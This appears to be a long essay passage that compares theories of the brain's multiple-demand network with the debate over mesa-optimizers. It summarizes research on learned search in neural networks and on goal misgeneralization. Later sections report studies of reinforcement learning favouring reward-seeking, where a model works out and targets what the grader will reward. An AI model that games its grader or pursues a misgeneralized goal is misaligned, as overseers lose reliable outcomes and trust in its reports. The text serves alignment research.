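At 10 cents medium effort is best, and at 30 cents strong effort is worthwhile. In the full theory, an outcome's value is its immediate reward plus the highest EVC available from there, discounted because it lies in the future. People might therefore put effort into a task that pays little now because it leads to one that pays more.

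A controller that worked like this would be an optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it would compare candidate signals on an explicit measure and choose the best. But it would never work out the colour of the ink. The MD network could therefore be a controller and still contain an optimizer, as long as the optimizer searches over ways of directing other regions rather than over answers. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that the theory also accounts for control without a homunculus.

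There is better evidence that the anterior cingulate helps adjust control than there is about how it does so. Shenhav and colleagues describe scans by Kouneiher and colleagues in which the region's activity rose with both the reward on offer and the difficulty of the task. They also cite Sheth and colleagues, who tested patients before and after surgery that destroys a small part of the region. People usually respond faster to a conflicting item if the previous item also conflicted, and the surgery eliminated this benefit. But a learned rule such as "after a conflict, concentrate harder" would produce the same adjustment without comparing any signals, much as the lookup controller picks a module. Cipolotti and colleagues also found no link between anterior cingulate damage and poor Stroop scores.

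The mechanism is still in dispute. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) keeps the idea of weighing outcomes against effort but links motivation and control to a wider network that includes the anterior insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (2025) offers a learning model instead and calls the region's computations "still unclear". Another group had concluded that learning models fit activity in the anterior cingulate cortex better than a control model does. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) questions the evidence for that control model, which also casts doubt on the comparison.

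### Optimization without a search inside

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thinks the 2019 definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes *selection* as trying candidates, getting feedback on each and outputting the best, so that only the final choice matters. In *control*, a system follows a single path through the world, and every step affects what it can do next. His main example is a heat-seeking missile, which gets one flight. It may track its target with a simple model and steer by a formula, without comparing alternatives.

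Demski uses "control" differently from the debate about the MD network, where a controller directs other brain regions. In his sense, both versions of the robot are control processes, because each delivery happens only once. The predicting controller also contains a selection process, as a chess program does when it compares many moves before making one. Demski says the best known way to build powerful controllers is to put a search inside them, but he suspects that systems become "agent-like" before they reach that point.

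He also points out that an efficient search needs control, since each evaluation takes time and something has to decide which candidate to evaluate next. This makes the two readings of the MD network harder to separate. The prefrontal network in Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar's planning model directs a search in this way, and that control is much of what makes the search succeed.

Alex Flint goes further and ignores internal structure altogether. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of end states, even when something disturbs it on the way. A group of people building a house from a plan qualifies, because they will rebuild a wall that somebody knocks down overnight. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all stop.

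Flint's definition applies to the robot, the parcels and the building together, and under it optimization comes in degrees. The system brings parcels to their destination from many starting points with the lookup controller, and does so in more situations with the predicting controller, including a power cut with a heavy parcel. A drawback is that very simple things can qualify, such as a metal bar whose temperature evens out after someone heats one end. The definition can show that a brain reliably pursues an end state, but it isn't designed to show which part does the choosing.

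### Harmful generalization without search

Matthew Barnett objects mainly that the 2019 definition leaves out systems that could be just as dangerous. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, he argues that even humans don't meet it, because most human optimization is implicit. People usually consider three or four options at most when making a decision. He thinks most of the optimization happens in the heuristics that suggest those options, and he sees little reason to think the brain compares them using an explicit objective.

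*Malign generalization without internal search* describes an agent that learns to land a spacecraft in a simulation where the landing pad is always red. The agent ends up with three rules: steer left if red ground is to the left, steer right if it is to the right, and descend if it is directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the agent will land skilfully in the crater, even though it has no internal search and no explicit objective.

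Barnett adds that an agent of this kind need not be simple. Its rules could call powerful subroutines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. The subroutine would search, but a failure could come from the rule that called it at the wrong time. A controller that uses rules to pick among specialists, some of which search, would fit this description.

Evan Hubinger replied that such an agent is still an optimizer, with an objective that depends on the situation. He also expects, though he is unsure, that a system would need search to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that one can always invent an objective that fits an agent's behaviour. Suppose a person will become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say the person is maximizing the chance of becoming a doctor after heads and a lawyer after tails, but this describes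 the person no better than the two rules do.

A reply to Barnett's claim about humans, in the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, uses three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. Suppose the prison has five layers of security that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, Carol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five open. Bob can look for a way to make them fail together, so he is nearly as dangerous as Alice. This seems right, and it suggests that a brain or a network could be a dangerous optimizer even if it rarely searched.

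Later work has mostly followed Barnett in separating the danger from the mechanism. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, agreed that talk of mesa-optimization is too specific. He considered the main claim to be that a system's goals can differ from the standard that training used to select it, a claim that doesn't depend on search. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure without the 2019 paper's structural assumptions.

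Researchers also dispute whether training would favour search at all. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that each candidate a network evaluates uses up part of its fixed computation, which could go to better heuristics instead. Training might therefore favour control, even control organized in levels. The argument is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, since they can use far more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one.

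### Goals that come from outside the learner

The 2019 definition assumes that training discovers the searching algorithm. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020), Steven Byrnes describes a system in which programmers write an algorithm that learns, models the world and plans. A separate part monitors the algorithm and sends it signals, such as rewards. The algorithm infers what the rewards have in common, adopts this as a goal and plans to achieve it. Programmers may not be able to write the goal into the code, because the algorithm starts without the concepts needed to represent it. For example, a robot can't have the goal of delivering a parcel until it has learned what a parcel is.

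Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with structures below the cortex steering the neocortex. The neocortex is the brain's layered outer sheet, and it contains most of the MD network and most of the specialist regions. Someone who loves a new food gains a goal of eating it again, and may plan a trip to a different shop to get it. People can also avoid being steered, for example by refusing a drug because they fear addiction. Byrnes notes that humans fit the 2019 account too, since evolution searched for the design of the whole brain. He later argued against using evolution as an analogy for how people will build advanced AI.

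A steered optimizer isn't strictly a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote its search algorithm, but its goals can still differ from the reward formula. The steered optimizer idea doesn't show whether the MD network is a general problem solver or a control and routing system, because both the network and the specialists are steered. It does make the network a less likely source of the brain's goals. Similarly, in the expected value of control theory, the anterior cingulate compares control signals using values that come from regions such as the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula.

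### When the whole loop searches

Another possibility is that the controller and the specialists search together although none of them does so alone. The robot could choose a route in these steps:

1. The controller names the modules one at a time in a fixed order.
2. Each module estimates how long it would take.
3. A gate compares the estimate with the one in memory and keeps the shorter.
4. When the list ends, the robot uses the module in memory.

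When the parcel is heavy and the power is out, the stairs module estimates 6 minutes, and the loop stores the stairs and that time in memory. The lift module gives no estimate. The ramp module estimates 5 minutes, so the ramp replaces the stairs in memory. The controller only runs through a list, each module estimates only its own time, and the gate only compares two numbers. Yet the loop makes the same choice as the predicting controller in every situation.

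Some models of the brain have this form. In *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, circuits linking the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia handle proposed actions and predicted outcomes separately, and a complex decision takes several passes through them. Arakawa (2024) built a simpler version in *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop*, in which the cortex suggests an action and the basal ganglia learn from reward whether to carry it out. Accepting or rejecting a single suggestion only filters actions, but the process becomes a search if the cortex keeps making suggestions until one is accepted.

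A contributor to the discussion of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms* makes the general point that parts which only do control, in Demski's sense, might together approximate search well. The 2019 definition applies to the whole network, so it can cover this case if the loop scores its options on an explicit objective. On this view, researchers could find that the MD network only does control and still have to conclude that the brain is an optimizer.

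### Where a wrong objective could sit

Suppose that the robot's training reward was 10 points per delivery, minus 1 point per minute and minus 10 for a broken parcel, but that none of the training parcels was fragile. Both controllers have learned only about time. Given a glass vase, both choose the stairs, and the jolting breaks it. The robot scores 10 − 2 − 10 = −2, when the lift would have earned 10 − 3 = 7. Each position implies a different place to look for the fault:

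| Position | Where the wrong objective could sit |
|---|---|
| 2019 definition | In the standard that the search uses, here minutes. The lookup controller has no such standard |
| Demski's control | Possibly in no single place, so an observer may have to infer it from behaviour |
| Flint's definition | In the end states that the robot, parcels and building tend toward as a whole |
| Barnett's argument | In the rules for recognizing a situation or responding to it, as well as in any search |
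| Byrnes's steered optimizers | In the reward signal, or in the goals that the learner formed from it |
| Search by the whole loop | In the suggestions, the estimates, the comparison or the way they interact |

Whether the controller counts as a mesa-optimizer affects how easily people can repair the system. Adding breakage to the predicting controller's score corrects all its choices at once, if it can predict what will break. With the lookup controller, someone has to find and change every row that sends a fragile parcel up the stairs. But a wrong score is more dangerous than a wrong row, because the predicting controller applies it in situations that nobody anticipated. If throwing parcels down a stairwell were an option, a controller whose score counted only minutes might choose it.

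Barnett worries that tools for reading an explicit objective out of a network would find nothing in a system of rules. Hubinger thinks fixed rules for switching between objectives would be fairly easy to read. He is more concerned about an objective that keeps changing in response to the system's own search, which he says seems to happen in humans.

A bad choice can also come from a wrong prediction. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) distinguishes comparing real things from searching through a record of them. Someone choosing a rock by weight can compare rocks directly on a balance, or weigh them all and search a spreadsheet of the results. Using the spreadsheet introduces more possible errors, such as a faulty scale or picking up the wrong rock at the end. If the predicting controller sends the robot to a broken lift, its objective may be fine but its model of the building may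 be out of date.

When the whole loop does the searching, a fault may not lie in any one part. Barnett's readers discussed ants, which search for food as a colony even if no single ant does. Ants sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die, although no ant has that goal.

A controller that never scores options can also bias the result by leaving some out. If it omits the ramp, the robot will never take it, however well the ramp would have scored. The MD network could bias a search in the hippocampus in the same way, by directing attention during planning, and examining only the part that compares routes would miss this.

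## What each reading implies for trained neural networks

Whether a trained network learns to search may depend on how varied its tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a network that plays it gains nothing from searching. Chess has too many positions for simple rules to be enough. Stored rules would have to cover every position that might come up, while a network that searches only has to deal with the one on the board. The more a network's tasks differ, the more it should gain from one reusable search procedure instead of many stored solutions.

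They turn this into a formula. Suppose that N situations each need a completely different policy, and that training can apply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can spend f(x) of those bits on building a search, which then adds x bits of its own in whatever situation the network meets. The rest of the budget goes on stored solutions, divided among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets this many bits:

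(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training should favour the x that makes this total largest. With a budget of 1,000 bits and a made-up cost of f(x) = 10x², the results are:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With ten situations there is almost no reason to search. With 1,000, the whole budget should go into building the search.

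Hubinger and colleagues add that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be simpler than what it replaces. Listing every turn of a long route through a maze takes more information than describing a method for finding a route through any maze. But a penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance over search. Training also changes a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may not improve the score.

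The formula's most questionable assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. The 64 tasks that Cole and colleagues gave people came from only 12 rules. If something can combine the rules, the training budget can be split among 12 rules instead of 64 tasks, and in the example above the best x falls from 3.2 bits to 0.6. Tasks that recombine familiar parts are therefore a much weaker reason to expect search than the same number of unrelated tasks.

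### Three ways to handle many tasks

Like many trained neural networks, brains have to handle varied tasks, so each reading of the multiple-demand (MD) network is a claim about what kind of system can result.

If the multiple-demand network is a general problem solver, the brain has developed one set of components that proposes and scores candidate solutions to very different kinds of problems. An artificial network trained on enough tasks might likewise learn a single shared optimizer, and a flaw in that optimizer's objective could affect everything the network does.

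If the controller reading is right, the general part can use little compute, because it only has to recognize the kind of problem and send the relevant information to the right specialist. Some specialists may search for solutions, as the hippocampus may do when it generates routes, but each would do so only for its own kind of problem.

A network could also search only by looping over many steps, like the delivery robot that got an estimate from each module and kept the shortest. Examining a single step would then reveal routing but not the search.

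### Small networks trained on many tasks

The simplest test is to train one network on many tasks and examine its units. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 20 laboratory tasks involving memory, decisions and categories, with an input identifying the task on each trial. After training, the network's units had formed clusters that specialized in different processes, and the network could sometimes do one task by combining the instructions for others.

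Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, identified some of the reusable parts. For example, a network used the same pattern of activity to remember a direction in every task that required it. Disabling a cluster of units impaired performance on the tasks that depended on its part, but not on others. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, replaced the task input with written instructions, which a pretrained language model converted into numbers. Their best networks averaged 83% correct on tasks they had never practised.

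These networks seem to fit the controller reading, since a signal selects and combines practised parts. But the tasks made any other result very unlikely. As in Cole's experiment, the instruction specified what to do, so the network never had to come up with candidate solutions. The tasks also shared many parts, which is when there is the least reason to search, according to the formula.

### Planning inside game-playing networks

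Sokoban requires planning because the player has to push boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of how boxes move.

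The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid over the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go in a particular direction, such as right. The network builds its plan in these channels roughly as follows:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target as possible pieces of a path.
2. Learned connections extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
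3. An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps. Another path can then take its place.
4. Where two pieces conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network relies on these stored paths. When they wiped the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of puzzles the network solved dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. That is only one level, but a store of memorized solutions would not have helped the network solve it.

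*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a network of this kind extends several plans in parallel, seems to evaluate them, and improves them when it has extra time to compute. This is search in the sense used here, and it closely resembles the prefrontal model by Jensen, Behrens and colleagues, in which activity spreads from both the start and the goal and competing routes suppress one another. The objective is harder to locate, because the goal enters as the target squares from which paths grow, and the network may not have a separate score for comparing finished plans.

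Similar evidence exists for chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network used by Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single best line of play, they could decode the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. This shows that the network represents future moves, but it doesn't show how many alternatives the network compares.

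The Sokoban network is good evidence that training can produce a planner without being designed to, but poor evidence for a general problem solver. Its connections encode how boxes move in one game, and they couldn't plan a delivery round or a proof. In the brain's terms, it is a specialised system that uses search. Its training covered many levels, but all had the same rules, which favours learning one method for that game and gives no reason to learn one that works outside it.

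More open-ended training also leads to planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) placed recurrent agents in simulated worlds where they had to explore, remember patches of food and survive. The agents developed what the researchers call implicit planning and behaved similarly to foraging rodents and insects. Insects have no cortex, so this kind of planning evidently doesn't need anything like an MD network.

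### Specialists inside language models

Language models are a better test of variety because they train on text about almost everything. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialized parts in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on how physical objects behave, and 9 on people's feelings, beliefs and relationships. Each group of tasks corresponds to a network in the human brain, with formal reasoning corresponding to the MD network.

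For each task, the researchers prepared pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They gave each neuron in the models' feed-forward layers a score:

score = (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and affects the answer. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model.

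They then compared tasks by dividing the number of neurons two tasks share by the number in either set. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, or about 457 and 117 shared neurons, with 2,000 neurons per task. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, during another task, replaced each neuron's activity with what it would have been on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains.

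| Domain of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The finer divisions seem to appear only in models that can solve the problems. GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else. Shared vocabulary, such as words for people in problems about people, is therefore a less likely explanation for these divisions, because GPT-2 also represents the meanings of those words.

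The case for specialists is therefore strong, but the match with the brain is less certain. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to brain networks based on general knowledge of those networks, and they note that many of the tasks have not been tested in a scanner. Their formal reasoning group includes logic, yet Kean and colleagues found that the MD network responded no more to hard deductions than to easy ones. Later work describes a separate human network that responds to both deduction and arithmetic. The models' formal reasoning neurons may correspond to that network. If so, the study has not found a counterpart of the MD network.

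### How a controller could escape notice

The scoring method would probably miss a controller even if the models had one, because it multiplies a neuron's change in activity between two prompts by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron. Suppose one neuron carries the instruction to add. Its activity is 5 for both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and the answer's sensitivity to it is high, at 2, but its score is (5 − 5) × 2 = 0. A neuron that responds to the last digit, with activities of 3 and 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, scores (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. The method would therefore select the digit neuron and miss the instruction neuron, although the model might not add at all without the instruction.

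The study also examined only neurons in the feed-forward layers. It left out attention heads, which move information from one word to another and do much of what routing would require. Each task needed only one short answer, so a search over several steps could not appear.

The overlap between domains is small but well above chance. The top 0.1% of neurons for one task, a set of 2,000, shares over 100 neurons with the top 0.1% for another, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 2. The extra shared neurons could belong to a shared controller, or they could do something routine that every task needs, such as putting an answer into the right form.

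The existing data might separate these possibilities. Most pairs differ in content, but a few differ in instruction. One sorting task switches from ascending to descending order, some logic problems from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?", and a physical task from the object that is easier to stack to the one that is harder. A neuron that encodes the current rule should respond differently to the two versions. If the neurons for these tasks overlapped across domains much more than the neurons for other tasks do, that would suggest a shared controller.

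Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped a model's internal features by which tasks activate them. They settled on 270 clusters, many of which had counterparts in other models. The clusters behind lower-level abilities, such as perceiving and retrieving information, were more densely connected than those behind higher-level ones. A single central controller would more naturally appear as a highly connected hub at a high level. But the levels come from a scheme the researchers chose in advance, so the result counts only mildly against a hub.

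### Strategies that spread from task to task

After learning from text, language models usually go through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where a model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that.

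The reasoning is similar to the formula's, with practice in place of bits. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice, split evenly among its environments, and that half the benefit of practising a general strategy carries over to other environments, while none of the benefit of practising a local trick does. In a single environment, both get 1,000 rounds. With ten environments, a local trick gets 100 rounds in each, and the general strategy gets the equivalent of 550 (100 plus half of the other 900). With 100 environments, the figures are 10 and 505.

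In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same process, more environments lead to more reward-seeking, assuming that reward-seeking helps on average from the start and transfers at least as well as local skills do. A reader of the post objected that arithmetic also transfers well but has nothing to do with reward. Varied training may therefore favour general skills of every kind, not only search.

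Reward-seeking could also fit the controller reading. Working out what the grader will reward determines which goal the network pursues, and specialized parts of the network could still do all the work of reaching it. A general controller with the wrong goal would then be enough to cause trouble, even if it used little compute.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in one training run sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. We can't tell from two models whether the difference comes from the variety of the training, its length or something else. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that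 mixed training can produce either generalists or conditional policies, which behave differently in each environment. Which one results depends on how easy the environments are to tell apart and how strong the pressure to share circuitry is. On that account, plenty of spare capacity and clearly labelled tasks should produce something closer to a router with specialists.

### Do reasoning models search?

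Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. They are the clearest candidates for search by a loop, because a single pass through the network could do no more than propose, check or reject one idea.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, compared the length of this written reasoning with the time people need. In the study, 120 people each did 40 of 160 problems. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. After Arthur controlled for problem length, the seven reasoning models wrote more on problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. People also did worse on the problems that the models got wrong. They were right 82.5% of the time where DeepSeek-R1 had succeeded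 and 47.8% where it had failed.

Arthur argues that such problems offer no surface clues to their difficulty, so extra effort should reflect real search. This goes a bit too far, because the problems supplied both explanations, and the model had to score them but not propose any. Reasoning length also has the same weakness as MD activity, since it rises with difficulty whatever the model is doing. DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training for reasoning, showed a correlation of 0.20, and the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically reliable. Arthur also notes that written reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation, and that on some tasks meaningless filler works as well.

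### How good a guide is the brain?

Even a firm answer about the MD network would apply to artificial networks only as far as the two are alike. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each connection directly, whereas evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain's wiring only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and think it adds pressure for compact designs, which may favour search. If so, evolution pushed harder toward a general problem solver than training does, and finding one in the MD network would be weaker evidence than it seems that trained networks contain one too.

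One reply is that selection works similarly in both. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait's average level, to reinforcement learning. In its experiments, a trait earned no reward itself but tended to accompany actions that did, and the equation closely tracked the trait's level during training. This supports using evolutionary ideas to predict which existing behaviours will spread, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict which new mechanisms will arise. In the same experiments, a trait that no action displayed could not spread at all.

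Another difference is that people learn throughout life, while a network's connections usually stay fixed once training ends. Some of what an adult's MD network does may come from years of schooling. Comparing a training run with a lifetime instead of with evolution makes the analogy closer, but the basic layout of the MD network would then correspond to the architecture that engineers choose before training, not to something that training discovered.

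The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and keeping most neurons quiet during any one task reduces that use a lot, so specialist regions might exist mainly to save energy. Han and colleagues have a good reply, because their models formed specialists although nothing in training penalized active neurons. They suggest that separation prevents interference, both when several kinds of reasoning happen at once and when learning one skill would disturb another. Limits on energy and time could still affect how much a brain searches. If a penalty on running time discourages search, as Hubinger and colleagues expect, a reasoning model that can run for thousands of steps may search more than a brain does.

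The last difficulty is that all human brains share one basic design, so studying them alone can't show which features any capable system would need. Han and colleagues treat language models as a second case, much as biologists compare bats and whales, which evolved echolocation separately. But the models aren't fully independent of human brains, because they learned from text that people wrote. The Sokoban network and the foraging agents are more independent because they learned without human text, but their skills are narrow.

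### Findings that would favour each design

The missing experiment is to train one network on several unlike problems that all need search, such as Sokoban, the knapsack problem and logic puzzles, and then look for shared parts. Researchers can record every unit and change any of them, which they can't do in a brain. Different results would favour different designs:

| Design | What researchers would find |
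|---|---|
| One shared optimizer | The same components hold candidates and their scores in every kind of problem. Disabling them harms finding an answer much more than checking one that somebody supplies, whatever the problem |
| A router with specialists | Some shared components change with the task but hold no candidates. Giving them the signal for a different task makes the network apply the wrong specialist competently |
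| Search by the whole loop | Each step proposes or checks one candidate. Deleting the record of rejected candidates between steps makes the network return to them |

Shared components alone would not be enough to support the problem-solver reading, since every task might need the same part to read the input or format the answer. The comparison between finding and checking answers is meant to rule this out. It also needs to control for difficulty, as in the proposed knapsack experiment. Researchers could do this by choosing supplied answers that are harder to check, so that the intact network does equally well at both.
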